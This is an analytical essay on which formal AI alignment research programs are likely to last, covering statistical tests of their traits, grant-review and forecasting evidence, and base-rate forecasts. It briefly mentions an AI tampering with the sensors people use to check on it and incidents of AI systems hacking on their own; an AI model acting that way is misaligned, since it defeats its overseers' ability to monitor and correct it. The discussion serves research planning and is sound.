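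The 2026 programme gets a 2 for empirical contact because of Anthropic and Theorem's work on real software. A 3 would require verified software to survive determined attackers, which ARIA's Red Team should test. The programme also gets a 2 for scope, because a verified component is useful even if the rest of the programme fails, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about hardware and attackers that nobody can check completely. It gets a 1 for closeness because it checks the code and proofs that AI systems produce rather than studying how those systems learn.

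Neither version has produced a benefit for AI safety yet. A verified firewall at a waterworks wouldn't count as one, however valuable, because it wouldn't change how anyone trains, tests or releases an AI system. Some of ARIA's possible targets could count. One mentioned in the call is securing the software that runs AI models, and a developer might release a model only if that software had been verified.

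### Has the program survived?

ARIA still funds the programme, many of the same researchers work on it, and verified software was part of the idea from the beginning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes replacing old software with verified versions among its examples and names cybersecurity as a likely early success. According to Dalrymple's first thesis, any one of its three demonstrations would make the programme valuable. On this view, ARIA has kept the part that seemed most useful and urgent.

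The programme no longer tries to show directly that it could make superhuman AI safe, though some people supported the original plan because it might do so. Its home at ARIA has also been renamed from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Supermartingale certificates will probably last, but control engineers used them before the 2024 proposal and would have continued without it. Crediting the proposal with them would repeat the mistake of crediting quantilization with the KL penalty.

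The two versions are more accurately treated as separate programs. The original has neither succeeded nor been refuted, because ARIA dropped the two demonstrations that could have gone against it before either produced a result. The cybersecurity programme, which started in 2026, needs its own forecast. It scores higher for modest scope because it gave up the larger claim, so that score isn't evidence that the larger claim was sound. If the Blue Teams succeed, they will have shown that AI can help people verify important software, but somebody would still have to build a world model good enough to certify a general-purpose AI.

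## Do the traits predict survival?

The five programs' scores can help forecast which will last only if formal work with the traits is more likely to last. The evidence so far comes from four older formalisms. Outsiders still use three of them, and the fourth, tiling, barely counts as having lasted.

### Too few cases

If debate, quantilization and logical induction all had a trait that tiling lacked, that trait would match survival perfectly. But a trait assigned at random to three of the four programs would also match perfectly one time in four. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as good as the observed one when trait and survival are unrelated. With three survivors and one failure, it can't go below 0.25.

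More cases would help, but less than one might expect. The counts in this table are invented:

| | Survived | Abandoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the traits | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Without them | 2 | 8 | 10 |

A survival rate of 75% against 20% looks convincing. Fisher's exact test calculates how easily luck could produce it. There are 2,002 ways to pick five survivors from 14 programs. In 180 of them, exactly three survivors have the traits, and in another 10, all four programs with the traits survive. The one-sided p-value is therefore

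$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{10}{2}+\binom{4}{4}\binom{10}{1}}{\binom{14}{5}}=\frac{180+10}{2002}\approx 0.095$$

A result at least this good would occur by chance nearly one time in ten. If one of the three survivors with the traits had failed, the p-value would be 0.31, and if the fourth program had survived too, it would be 0.015. Reclassifying a single case could therefore change the conclusion, and at least two points are disputed: whether tiling survived, and whether the KL penalty descends from quantilization.

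### Traits chosen after the outcome

People looked for shared traits after they already knew which formalisms had lasted, and any small group has something in common. For example, the three clearer survivors all date from 2015 or later, while tiling dates from 2013. Date therefore separates these three from tiling perfectly, and none of the three official traits does.

The more traits someone considers, the more likely one is to fit by accident. If each of ten unrelated traits has a 9.5% chance of fitting as well as the one in the invented table, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.905^{10}$, or about 63%.

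### Success attracts experiments

A program's high score for empirical contact may be a result of its survival rather than a cause. For example, Google DeepMind would probably not have trained a Gemini model with debate if nobody had cared about debate.

Another invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 30 of 100 programs last, for reasons that have nothing to do with experiments. Their users then test 24 of the 30, while only 14 of the 70 abandoned programs are ever tested. Of the tested programs, 63% lasted, compared with 10% of the untested ones. Experiments would seem to predict survival very well, even though they had no effect on it.

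The other two traits can change too. Quantilization came closer to real training only because developers started building language models. A program's scope can widen when success attracts enough money to pursue a larger claim, or narrow when its backers change course, as happened at ARIA.

### Money, jobs and timing

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives some of the financial history in *What just happened?* (2026). In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Debate came out of OpenAI in 2018, and two of its three inventors, Christiano and Amodei, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant. The other three formalisms came from MIRI. With only four cases, debate's origin at OpenAI explains its wide use as well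 as any of the traits do.

The traits may also affect survival through funding. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy explained in 2017 that MIRI's kind of theory had won little support among AI researchers and so wouldn't attract many new people. If researchers like work that resembles their own, and funders follow researchers, then closeness to real training does predict survival, but for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the mathematics.

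Debate has also had a well-placed advocate in Irving, who has worked at two leading companies and a government institute. It was well timed too, since language models that could hold a debate arrived within a few years.

Commercial value, rather than the traits, could also explain why a program survived. According to the second part of *What just happened?*, OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. A company would adopt such a method regardless of its effect on safety. The KL penalty, which scored higher than quantilization in 2024 on both empirical contact and closeness, spread as part of this method.

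### The case for theory first

Some theorists think survival is the wrong thing to predict, so they would object even if the statistics were perfect. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC started with. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate and soon has some toy results, so he continues and funders continue to pay him. Bob's results are easy to see, but whether they make anyone safer is very hard to measure. After some years, most of the field works on tractable problems. Wentworth accepts that these could be the right problems, but the same people would have stayed and left either way. If so,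 debate's long survival is weak evidence that debate matters.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher glimpses the core of a problem, such as an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, sees no way to start, and turns to an easier version. ARC's history can be read this way. It has mostly set aside anomaly detection, the part of its plan that dealt with tampering, and now works on estimates that anyone can compare with a sampler's, which helps its empirical score. Whether this was progress or avoidance depends on whether beating sampling leads back to the original problem.

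In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair defends doing research without experiments. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what capable agents have in common, and it includes tiling, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. Altair argues that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so researchers can study it without building anything. Very powerful agents don't exist yet, and creating one for an experiment could be fatal. Altair thinks that current models don't show the relevant behaviour, and that researchers need to understand the facts they already have.

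The best precedent is Alan Turing's theory of computation, which he worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Theorists have also learned a lot about quantum computers before engineers could build useful ones. Altair's other example, that nuclear physicists got the first reactions mostly right on the first try, is weaker because the physicists had years of measurements to work from.

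A commenter on Altair's essay adds that counting survivors leaves out how valuable each success is. A program with a 2% chance of a result worth 100 units has twice the expected value of one certain to produce a result worth 1 unit. None of the three traits measures how valuable a program's success would be.

Preferring what worked at the time has also sometimes been a mistake. Ngo quotes Rif A. Saurous, who was a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002. Saurous recalls that members of the laboratory admired Yann LeCun's results with neural networks, but could not get the networks to train when they tried to replicate those results. They preferred methods that trained easily and had better theory, and learned about a decade later that this had been a serious mistake. Someone scoring research programs in 2000 would probably have made the same choice.

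### The case for experiments

Critics have called the early theory a castle in the clouds. Some of it assumed unlimited computing power or a clean boundary between an agent and the world. Neural networks run on limited computing power, and people can inspect and change their internals, yet many theorists kept their assumptions long after these networks came to dominate the field. The criticism applies less to newer programs. Infra-Bayesianism exists largely because its founders rejected the assumption that an agent can model the whole world, and ARC starts from a network's actual weights.

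Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that most of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover would be experimental. Cotra was sceptical of most alignment theory apart from ARC's, and disclosed a conflict of interest, being married to ARC's founder. But Cotra also thought many experiments addressed the less important difficulties, which is close to Wentworth's complaint.

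*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) gives a more general reason to prefer experiments. When a field has little data, a huge number of theories fit it equally well, and researchers have to choose between them based on their initial beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the field can stall indefinitely. With new data, researchers can correct a mistake early, but without it they may have to go back to their first premises.

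Another commenter on Altair's essay rejects the comparison with Turing as a selection effect. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalize. Researchers do have agents to study, including humans and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust its claims about the first dangerous AI.

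The commenter who defended Altair's approach replied that most experiments are forgotten too. Both are right, so famous successes can't show which approach works more often. Someone would also have to count the failures, and nobody has done that for the four older alignment formalisms either.

Researchers who avoid experiments can still end up choosing problems because they are easy. Ngo, who favours theory, notes that reinforcement learning theorists long concentrated on problems small enough to write out as a table, because it was easier to prove things about them. Learning theorists spent decades on models with too few parameters to fit their data perfectly, and this work explained little about neural networks.

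### Two readings of the past decade

Ngo concedes that events have largely borne out Christiano's argument that people might build human-level AI with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks Christiano's view failed as a plan for research. Safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified training on human feedback as a first step towards supervising systems smarter than people. In Ngo's view, that step helped turn chatbots into products and sped up the race to build stronger AI, while most of the later steps never came. The debate experiment with Gemini is a partial exception, though its gain in peak accuracy was small. Christiano disputes how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT.

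Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, disagrees in the comments on Ngo's second part. Marks points out that things could have been worse, since current AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and help with tasks that no program can grade. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Ngo attributes most of the good news to luck and mentions recent incidents of AI systems hacking on their own.

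They also disagree about how to recognize progress. Marks thinks useful applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones, and that Ngo's way of picking out promising work leaves people open to intellectual fads. Ngo thinks agent foundations is doing very well but finds it hard to explain why, and notes that other scientists can take decades to recognize a breakthrough. That may be true, but it doesn't help a funder decide what to support, because a failed program would look the same during those decades.

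Both sides cite singular learning theory as support. A commenter who thinks technical safety work has gone well lists it among the research that seems real, though not yet ready for practical use. Ngo also likes it, but counts it as evidence against the engineering approach because it didn't require hands-on work with language models. An early contributor to agent foundations describes that field as extremely fun mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AI systems companies are building now.

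### Will today's findings hold for stronger systems?

Most of this disagreement is about future AI. *My research agenda and work* divides the field into the study of current systems and theory about idealized agents, and points out that each relies on an unstated assumption about what later AI will be like. Empirical contact and closeness to real training are good signs if findings about today's networks carry over to much stronger ones. Otherwise, a program can score 3 on both traits and still be useless for those stronger networks.

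People can already collect some evidence on this by listing the main findings about language models from before 2023, having both sides predict which ones still hold, and checking them on the models of 2026, which are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning. If most of the findings still held, that would support the experimenters. The evidence so far is mixed. Gao and colleagues' formula held up well beyond the range in which they had chosen it, but that test used more selection, not a smarter model. The data weights from the patterning experiment worked on a larger Gemma model but did little for Llama.

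Theorists could look for the opposite trend, in which more capable models resemble ideal agents more closely, for example by making more consistent choices. That would be a reason to study ideal agents now. It would also weaken the argument for avoiding experiments, since Altair's objection is that current models don't yet show the behaviour. If the resemblance doesn't grow, the theory may describe agents that nobody will build.

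Neither test can rule out a change that appears only above human ability. But the same result across several jumps in capability would be better evidence than either side has now.

### A fairer test of the traits

To find out whether the traits predict anything, researchers would have to score abandoned programs as well as survivors, and score them as they stood at the start:

1. List every formal program in some record from the time, such as a funder's applications, so that forgotten ones are included.
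2. Leave out the four programs that suggested the traits.
3. Give several scorers only the documents from each program's first year, with names and institutions removed.
4. Record early funding, the founders' employers and any commercial use, then compare programs that are similar in these respects.
5. Check for outside use after the same number of years, perhaps eight, so that older programs have no advantage.

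The four known programs can serve only as a rehearsal, because anyone scoring them knows what happened. Their starting scores might be:

| Program | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness to real training | Outside use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling (2013) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Very little |
| Quantilization (2015) | 0 | 3 | 0 | Mainly theorists |
| Logical induction (2016) | 0 | 3 | 0 | A few theorists |
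| Debate (2018) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wide |

Debate scores 1 for empirical contact because of its experiment with handwritten digits, and only 1 for closeness because its theorem assumed perfect play. It leads by one point on each of these traits, but the two programs that only theorists use score higher on modest scope, so the three traits should be considered separately.

Two other proposals are closely related to debate. In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, many copies of an AI that imitates people work together on problems too hard for one person. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike developed, AI assistants help people judge the work of stronger AI. Ngo describes all three as possibly equivalent and recalls that around 2018 alignment researchers discussed amplification by far the most. All three had authors at leading companies and would have scored similarly on closeness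 to practice. Yet debate seems to have the largest following today, and by Ngo's account it is the only one with substantial theoretical results. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a theorem may help a program last even when the program is already close to practice.

A proper test needs many more cases. If the true survival rate were 60% for programs with a trait and 20% for programs without it, researchers would need about 45 programs, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Alignment may not have had that many formal programs. Researchers could add some from cryptography or control theory, but those fields have clearer problems and more patient funders, so the result might not apply to alignment.

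## How well people forecast which research pays off

Until someone runs that test, funders have to rely on their own judgment or that of experts. How far they can trust it depends on what they want to forecast: whether an experiment will produce a stated result, whether a project will lead to widely cited work, or whether a whole program will still matter in ten years. Anyone deciding whether to fund singular learning theory or infra-Bayesianism mainly needs the ten-year forecast, but nearly all the evidence is about forecasts of experiments and projects.

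### Grant review

The best data on projects come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score applications, and the NIH mostly funds them in order of score. Among 137,215 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. These figures compare applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, so the panels seem to learn something from a proposal that isn't in the applicant's CV.

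However, this knowledge helps little in choosing between two good proposals, because results vary so much. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 43 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If you pick one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers identify only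 the top 20% of applications, then choosing among those by lottery.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how often panels reject excellent work. The NIH occasionally funded applications with scores worse than 50, and these grants did better than their scores suggested. The officials who made the exceptions may have noticed something the panels missed.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that the NIH had eventually funded. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two reviewers' scores for different applications. This was a hard test because all the applications were good. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites somewhat better agreement in ordinary grant rounds, with values of 0.18–0.37 at the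 US National Science Foundation and 0.38–0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. On this scale, 0 means reviewers' scores have nothing in common and 1 means reviewers agree completely about how proposals differ.

There may be no easy way to reduce disagreement among reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for explanations in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined factors including the reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and the depth of the review, and most of the effects it found were small.

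In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. About seven years later, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, found no correlation between the accepted papers' quality scores from reviewers and their citations.

Even a perfect forecast of citations wouldn't tell alignment funders whether a program will change how developers train or release AI systems.

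### Predicting single experiments

People do better at predicting individual results. In a replication market, researchers trade shares that pay out if a repeat of a published experiment gives the same result, so the share price is a forecast. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined data from four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology and other social sciences, about half of which replicated. The markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the findings, and a survey of the participants did so for 71%.

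Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had online workers press two keys in alternation for ten minutes, under different kinds of payment and encouragement. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these conditions. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with accuracy. Non-experts predicted the amount of effort less accurately, but ranked the conditions just as well.

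Given both findings, a funder would probably do better to average several advisers' forecasts than to rely on the most eminent adviser's, and the advisers needn't all be senior. But the forecasts behind these findings were unusually easy to make and check, because the outcome was precise, the results came in within months, and forecasters could compare each case with many similar ones.

Formal programs produce some questions of this kind. Before the White-Box Estimation Challenge, for example, a market could have estimated the chance that a mechanistic method would beat sampling in Phase 1. But a forecaster could get every such question right and still not know whether the program will make any AI system safer.

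### Ten years ahead

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether experts can tell which research programs will matter in ten years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts on any subject that looked at least ten years ahead, and found none sound enough to teach much. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". Others made precise predictions but didn't state how confident they were. Most studies also had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether the forecasters were skilful or had just chosen easy questions. Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, which had some of the same problems.

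The closest evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts looking up to 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years, though Muehlhauser points out that it fell less than people often assume. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts, specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

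Expertise can therefore help over long periods, at least for some questions. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, so "no change" was usually a good guess. Forecasters judging a new research program have no similar default, except the pessimistic one that most programs achieve little.

A program's early reception may be misleading. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers that drew on very unusual combinations of earlier work. Over about 15 years, these papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in their field, but they had no such advantage in the first three years, so a funder who judged them then would have underrated them.

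### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

Alignment has one well-documented attempt to judge a formal program early. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and asked it for five of its best recent results. Four were about uncertainty in mathematics, and one was about systems that reason about their own proofs.

Four technical advisers assessed the work: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed it from outside. Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

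They found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and the total about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It gave the grant partly because it wasn't sure its assessment was right.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, had predicted the outside reviewers' verdicts in advance. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published the predictions:

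| Work | Chance Soares gave to a verdict of "good" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs | 10% | Impressive, and perhaps 20 people in the world could have started such a project |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Not very interesting or impressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | Adds very little, and one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |
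| "Optimal Predictors", a draft by Vanessa Kosoy | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews too |

Soares correctly expected a lukewarm response overall, but gave one of the lowest chances to the paper that most impressed its reviewer. Soares also expected nobody to find serious technical flaws. MIRI later posted clarifications of the proofs.

The fifth result was an early version of logical induction. It was still confidential, so Dewey and Christiano reviewed it without any outside reviewers. The result grew out of two of the papers in the table. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to respect the logical relations between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence" showed how to learn from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. The obvious methods for each interfered with the other, and trying to combine them led to logical induction.

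One of the advisers came close to seeing this. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" found no deep insight in it that would carry over to other problems. But the adviser called the conflict between MIRI's two notions of good reasoning perhaps more interesting, and said it might lead to something. Open Philanthropy designed the review process to judge papers one at a time, so it was poorly suited to finding value in how two papers relate.

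The verdict on quality changed within about a year. Open Philanthropy made its $3.75 million grant in 2017 partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers were still sceptical, on balance, that the research was valuable, and the review had convinced Open Philanthropy only that there was a "nontrivial chance" of the work being extremely valuable. It granted another $2.65 million in 2019.

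Two observers bet $1,000 at even odds on whether a funder's next evaluation of MIRI would be more favourable, and the one who doubted MIRI lost. Settled bets on formal programs are rare, and this one was about the funder's opinion rather than the usefulness of the work.

The advisers' forecast about usefulness has held up better. They agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems use deep learning. No developer is known to have relied on any of the five results in a safety decision, and only theorists still use logical induction.

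This suggests that experts may be able to judge whether a program fits the likely future of AI even when they misjudge its mathematics. But this is only one case, and the advisers weren't neutral, since Christiano and Amodei, two of debate's inventors, favoured approaches closer to machine learning. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, because a program that funders consider irrelevant will attract fewer people who could make it relevant.

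### A funder's own record

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach some milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports on 743 that had been scored by March 2022, out of 2,850. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

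$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, about what a forecaster would get by giving half the events a 68% chance and the other half 32%, if the events in each half happened at exactly those rates.

The score also shows where the staff fell short. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. For these predictions, the score breaks down roughly as

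$$0.217 \approx 0.250 + 0.004 - 0.037$$

The first number is the uncertainty in the outcomes, the second is the penalty for poor calibration, and the third is the reward for resolution, which could have been as high as 0.25. The staff mostly knew how uncertain they were, but they couldn't reduce the uncertainty by much. They were overconfident when they felt nearly sure. Predictions they gave more than a 90% chance came true only slightly more than half the time, though only eight of those had been scored.

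The record is of limited use for judging formal programs. Prieto's examples are about hiring, renewals and other milestones. The closest to research quality is a prediction that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the shorter ones, perhaps because staff made long-range predictions only when the question seemed manageable. Staff also usually scored their own predictions.

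Alignment researchers' forecasts about their own fields have been wrong in both directions. Timaeus was too optimistic about how soon it would make leading models safer, while Harwood and Gillen were too cautious about how soon AI could help settle the conjecture about natural latents.

### Machine forecasters

Language models can already predict some research results better than experts. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real version 81% of the time, and the neuroscientists 63%.

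In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well forecasters could predict which of two AI research ideas for solving the same problem would do better on benchmarks. A model the team trained for this task was right 77% of the time on pairs published after its training data ended. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, the model scored 64% and human experts scored 49%, about the same as guessing. The model was right only 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, which are the kind a funder has to judge.

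AI now forecasts general questions about the near future almost as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and the implied standard error of about 3 points means the true gap could be around 6 points in either direction. Individual professionals took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professional team by 12 points.

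*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion by comparing models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

Questions in these contests usually have answers within months. A bot can predict next quarter's car deliveries well and still be bad at predicting which mathematical framework will matter in 2036. Short-range skill probably helps a little, because a ten-year forecast is partly a series of shorter ones, but errors in the early forecasts carry through to the later ones. The bots also haven't existed long enough to have a ten-year record.

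Researchers could test a model's forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes. They would train it only on text from before 2016, give it the MIRI papers and other proposals from that year, and ask it to predict which would still have users in 2026. Today's ordinary models wouldn't provide a fair test because their training data includes what happened. The sample would also have to include forgotten proposals, and the test would still cover only one decade, during which AI changed unusually fast.

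### When a young program deserves pursuit

Philosophers of science have instead asked when it is reasonable to work on a program whose value nobody can establish yet. Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists should judge a whole series of theories rather than each theory separately. In his terms, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members won't give up, and other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

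The switch to wider, shallower networks after sampling won Phase 1 of ARC's contest was modest progress by Lakatos's standard. Wu and colleagues' formula had already implied that their methods would do better on such networks, and they did. Without that prediction, the switch would look like an attempt to protect the program's core from a bad result.

Lakatos wanted people to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades before experiments support them. He also warned that science has no "instant rationality", because only hindsight can show that one programme has decisively beaten another. One of his examples is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The evidence in 1860 would have supported a funder who rejected this idea, since chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5 and better measurements didn't bring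 it closer to a whole number. About a century after Prout's proposal, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms, about three-quarters with weight 35 and one-quarter with weight 37.

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard never gives a researcher reason to abandon a program, because if it is reasonable to wait for a struggling program to recover, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a degenerating program as long as they admit its poor record, but that journals and research foundations may refuse to support them. It can therefore be reasonable for a researcher to continue with a program and for a funder to drop it.

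In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separates accepting a theory from pursuing it, and offers a rule for pursuit that people can apply without waiting for the outcome. He argues that scientists should accept whichever approach has solved the most important problems, but can reasonably pursue one that has solved far fewer if it is currently solving them faster. His examples include Galileo's physics, which at first explained much less than Aristotle's but was making rapid progress.

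This rule suits formal alignment programs, since none has produced much in total. But a young program's rate of progress depends on a handful of results, and someone has to decide which problems count. If easy problems count as much as hard ones, the rule will favour whoever works on easy ones, which is Wentworth's complaint about the field. The scores for survival traits can't be used to measure the rate either, because they are ranks and don't show whether one program is gaining faster than another.

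Both philosophers also supported their rules with episodes whose outcomes they already knew. Neither tested whether someone using the rule before the outcomes were known would have picked the right programs more often than chance.

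## Making a forecast for the five programs

The scores show when one program does at least as well as another on every trait, but they don't give the probability a funder needs.

| Program | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness to real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, 2026 programme | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heuristic arguments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
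| Natural latents | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, 2024 proposal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Singular learning theory comes first because no other program beats it on any trait. Heuristic arguments do at least as well as the three programs below them on all three traits. Ranking them against the 2026 programme would require deciding whether closeness matters more than the other two traits. Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism also have no clear order because each beats the other on one trait.

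Some of these positions depend on a single judgement. Guaranteed-safe AI ranks second or joint last, depending on which version is scored. If Wentworth and Lorell's image editor counted as a failed test of their theory, natural latents would get a 1 for empirical contact and rank above infra-Bayesianism. Singular learning theory would lose its clear lead if it were scored on the larger plan to control how models generalize, because its score for scope would fall to 1. The position of heuristic arguments is more secure, since even a 2 for empirical contact would leave them behind singular learning theory.

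### The event, the date and the base rate

The forecast for each program is whether outsiders will rely on its quantity or guarantee in a documented safety decision about a real AI system. A reasonable deadline is 31 December 2031. The five programs will then be about 7 to 11 years old, roughly comparable to the four older formalisms, which are now 8 to 13 years old.

None of the older four is known to have produced this outcome, though debate has come closest. No successes in four cases doesn't mean that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which the coin-watching agent in Gelb's example used, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

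$$\frac{0+1}{4+2} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

This estimate is probably too high, because people remember these four programs and have forgotten others. Adding ten forgotten failures would reduce it to 1/16, or about 6%. But someone who credits quantilization with the KL penalty would count one success in four and get 33%. The calculations below assume a base rate of 15%, which is somewhat generous.

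### How far to adjust for the traits

The easiest way to adjust a probability is to convert it to odds, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.176. If good scores doubled the odds to 0.353, the probability would rise to about 26%. If they multiplied the odds by only 1.2, it would rise to about 17%.

The smaller adjustment fits the evidence better, since four cases can't establish that the traits predict anything. Suppose there is one chance in five that good scores really double the odds, and four in five that they make no difference. The average is then

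$$0.2 \times 26\% + 0.8 \times 15\% \approx 17\%$$

By similar reasoning, we should divide the odds for a program with poor scores by about 1.2, which gives 13%. The forecasts for programs with the best and worst scores differ by less than five percentage points, much less than the uncertainty about the base rate.

### The chance that at least one succeeds

A funder could support all five programs. If each had an independent 15% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

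$$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%$$

But the programs could all fail for the same reason. Superhuman AI might arrive before any of them is ready, or developers might refuse to delay a release because of a theoretical result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that conditions will suit formal work, and that each program then has a 30% chance, but none otherwise. Each program still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

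$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.7^5) \approx 42\%$$

If conditions had only a 25% chance of being suitable, and each program then had a 60% chance, the figure would be about 25%.

Resolution's founders want singular learning theory, debate and possibly heuristic arguments in the same organization because they hope one program's partial success will fill gaps in another. This could raise each program's chance of success, but sharing management and, so far, a funder also makes the programs more likely to fail together.

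### The forecast of ARC's director

In August 2026 Christiano published a forecast for heuristic arguments in *Returning to ARC*. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. This would require all of the following:

- ARC can find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work on models trained on real-world data.
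- The explanations lead to estimates as accurate as ARC wants, including answers to questions that sampling can't handle.

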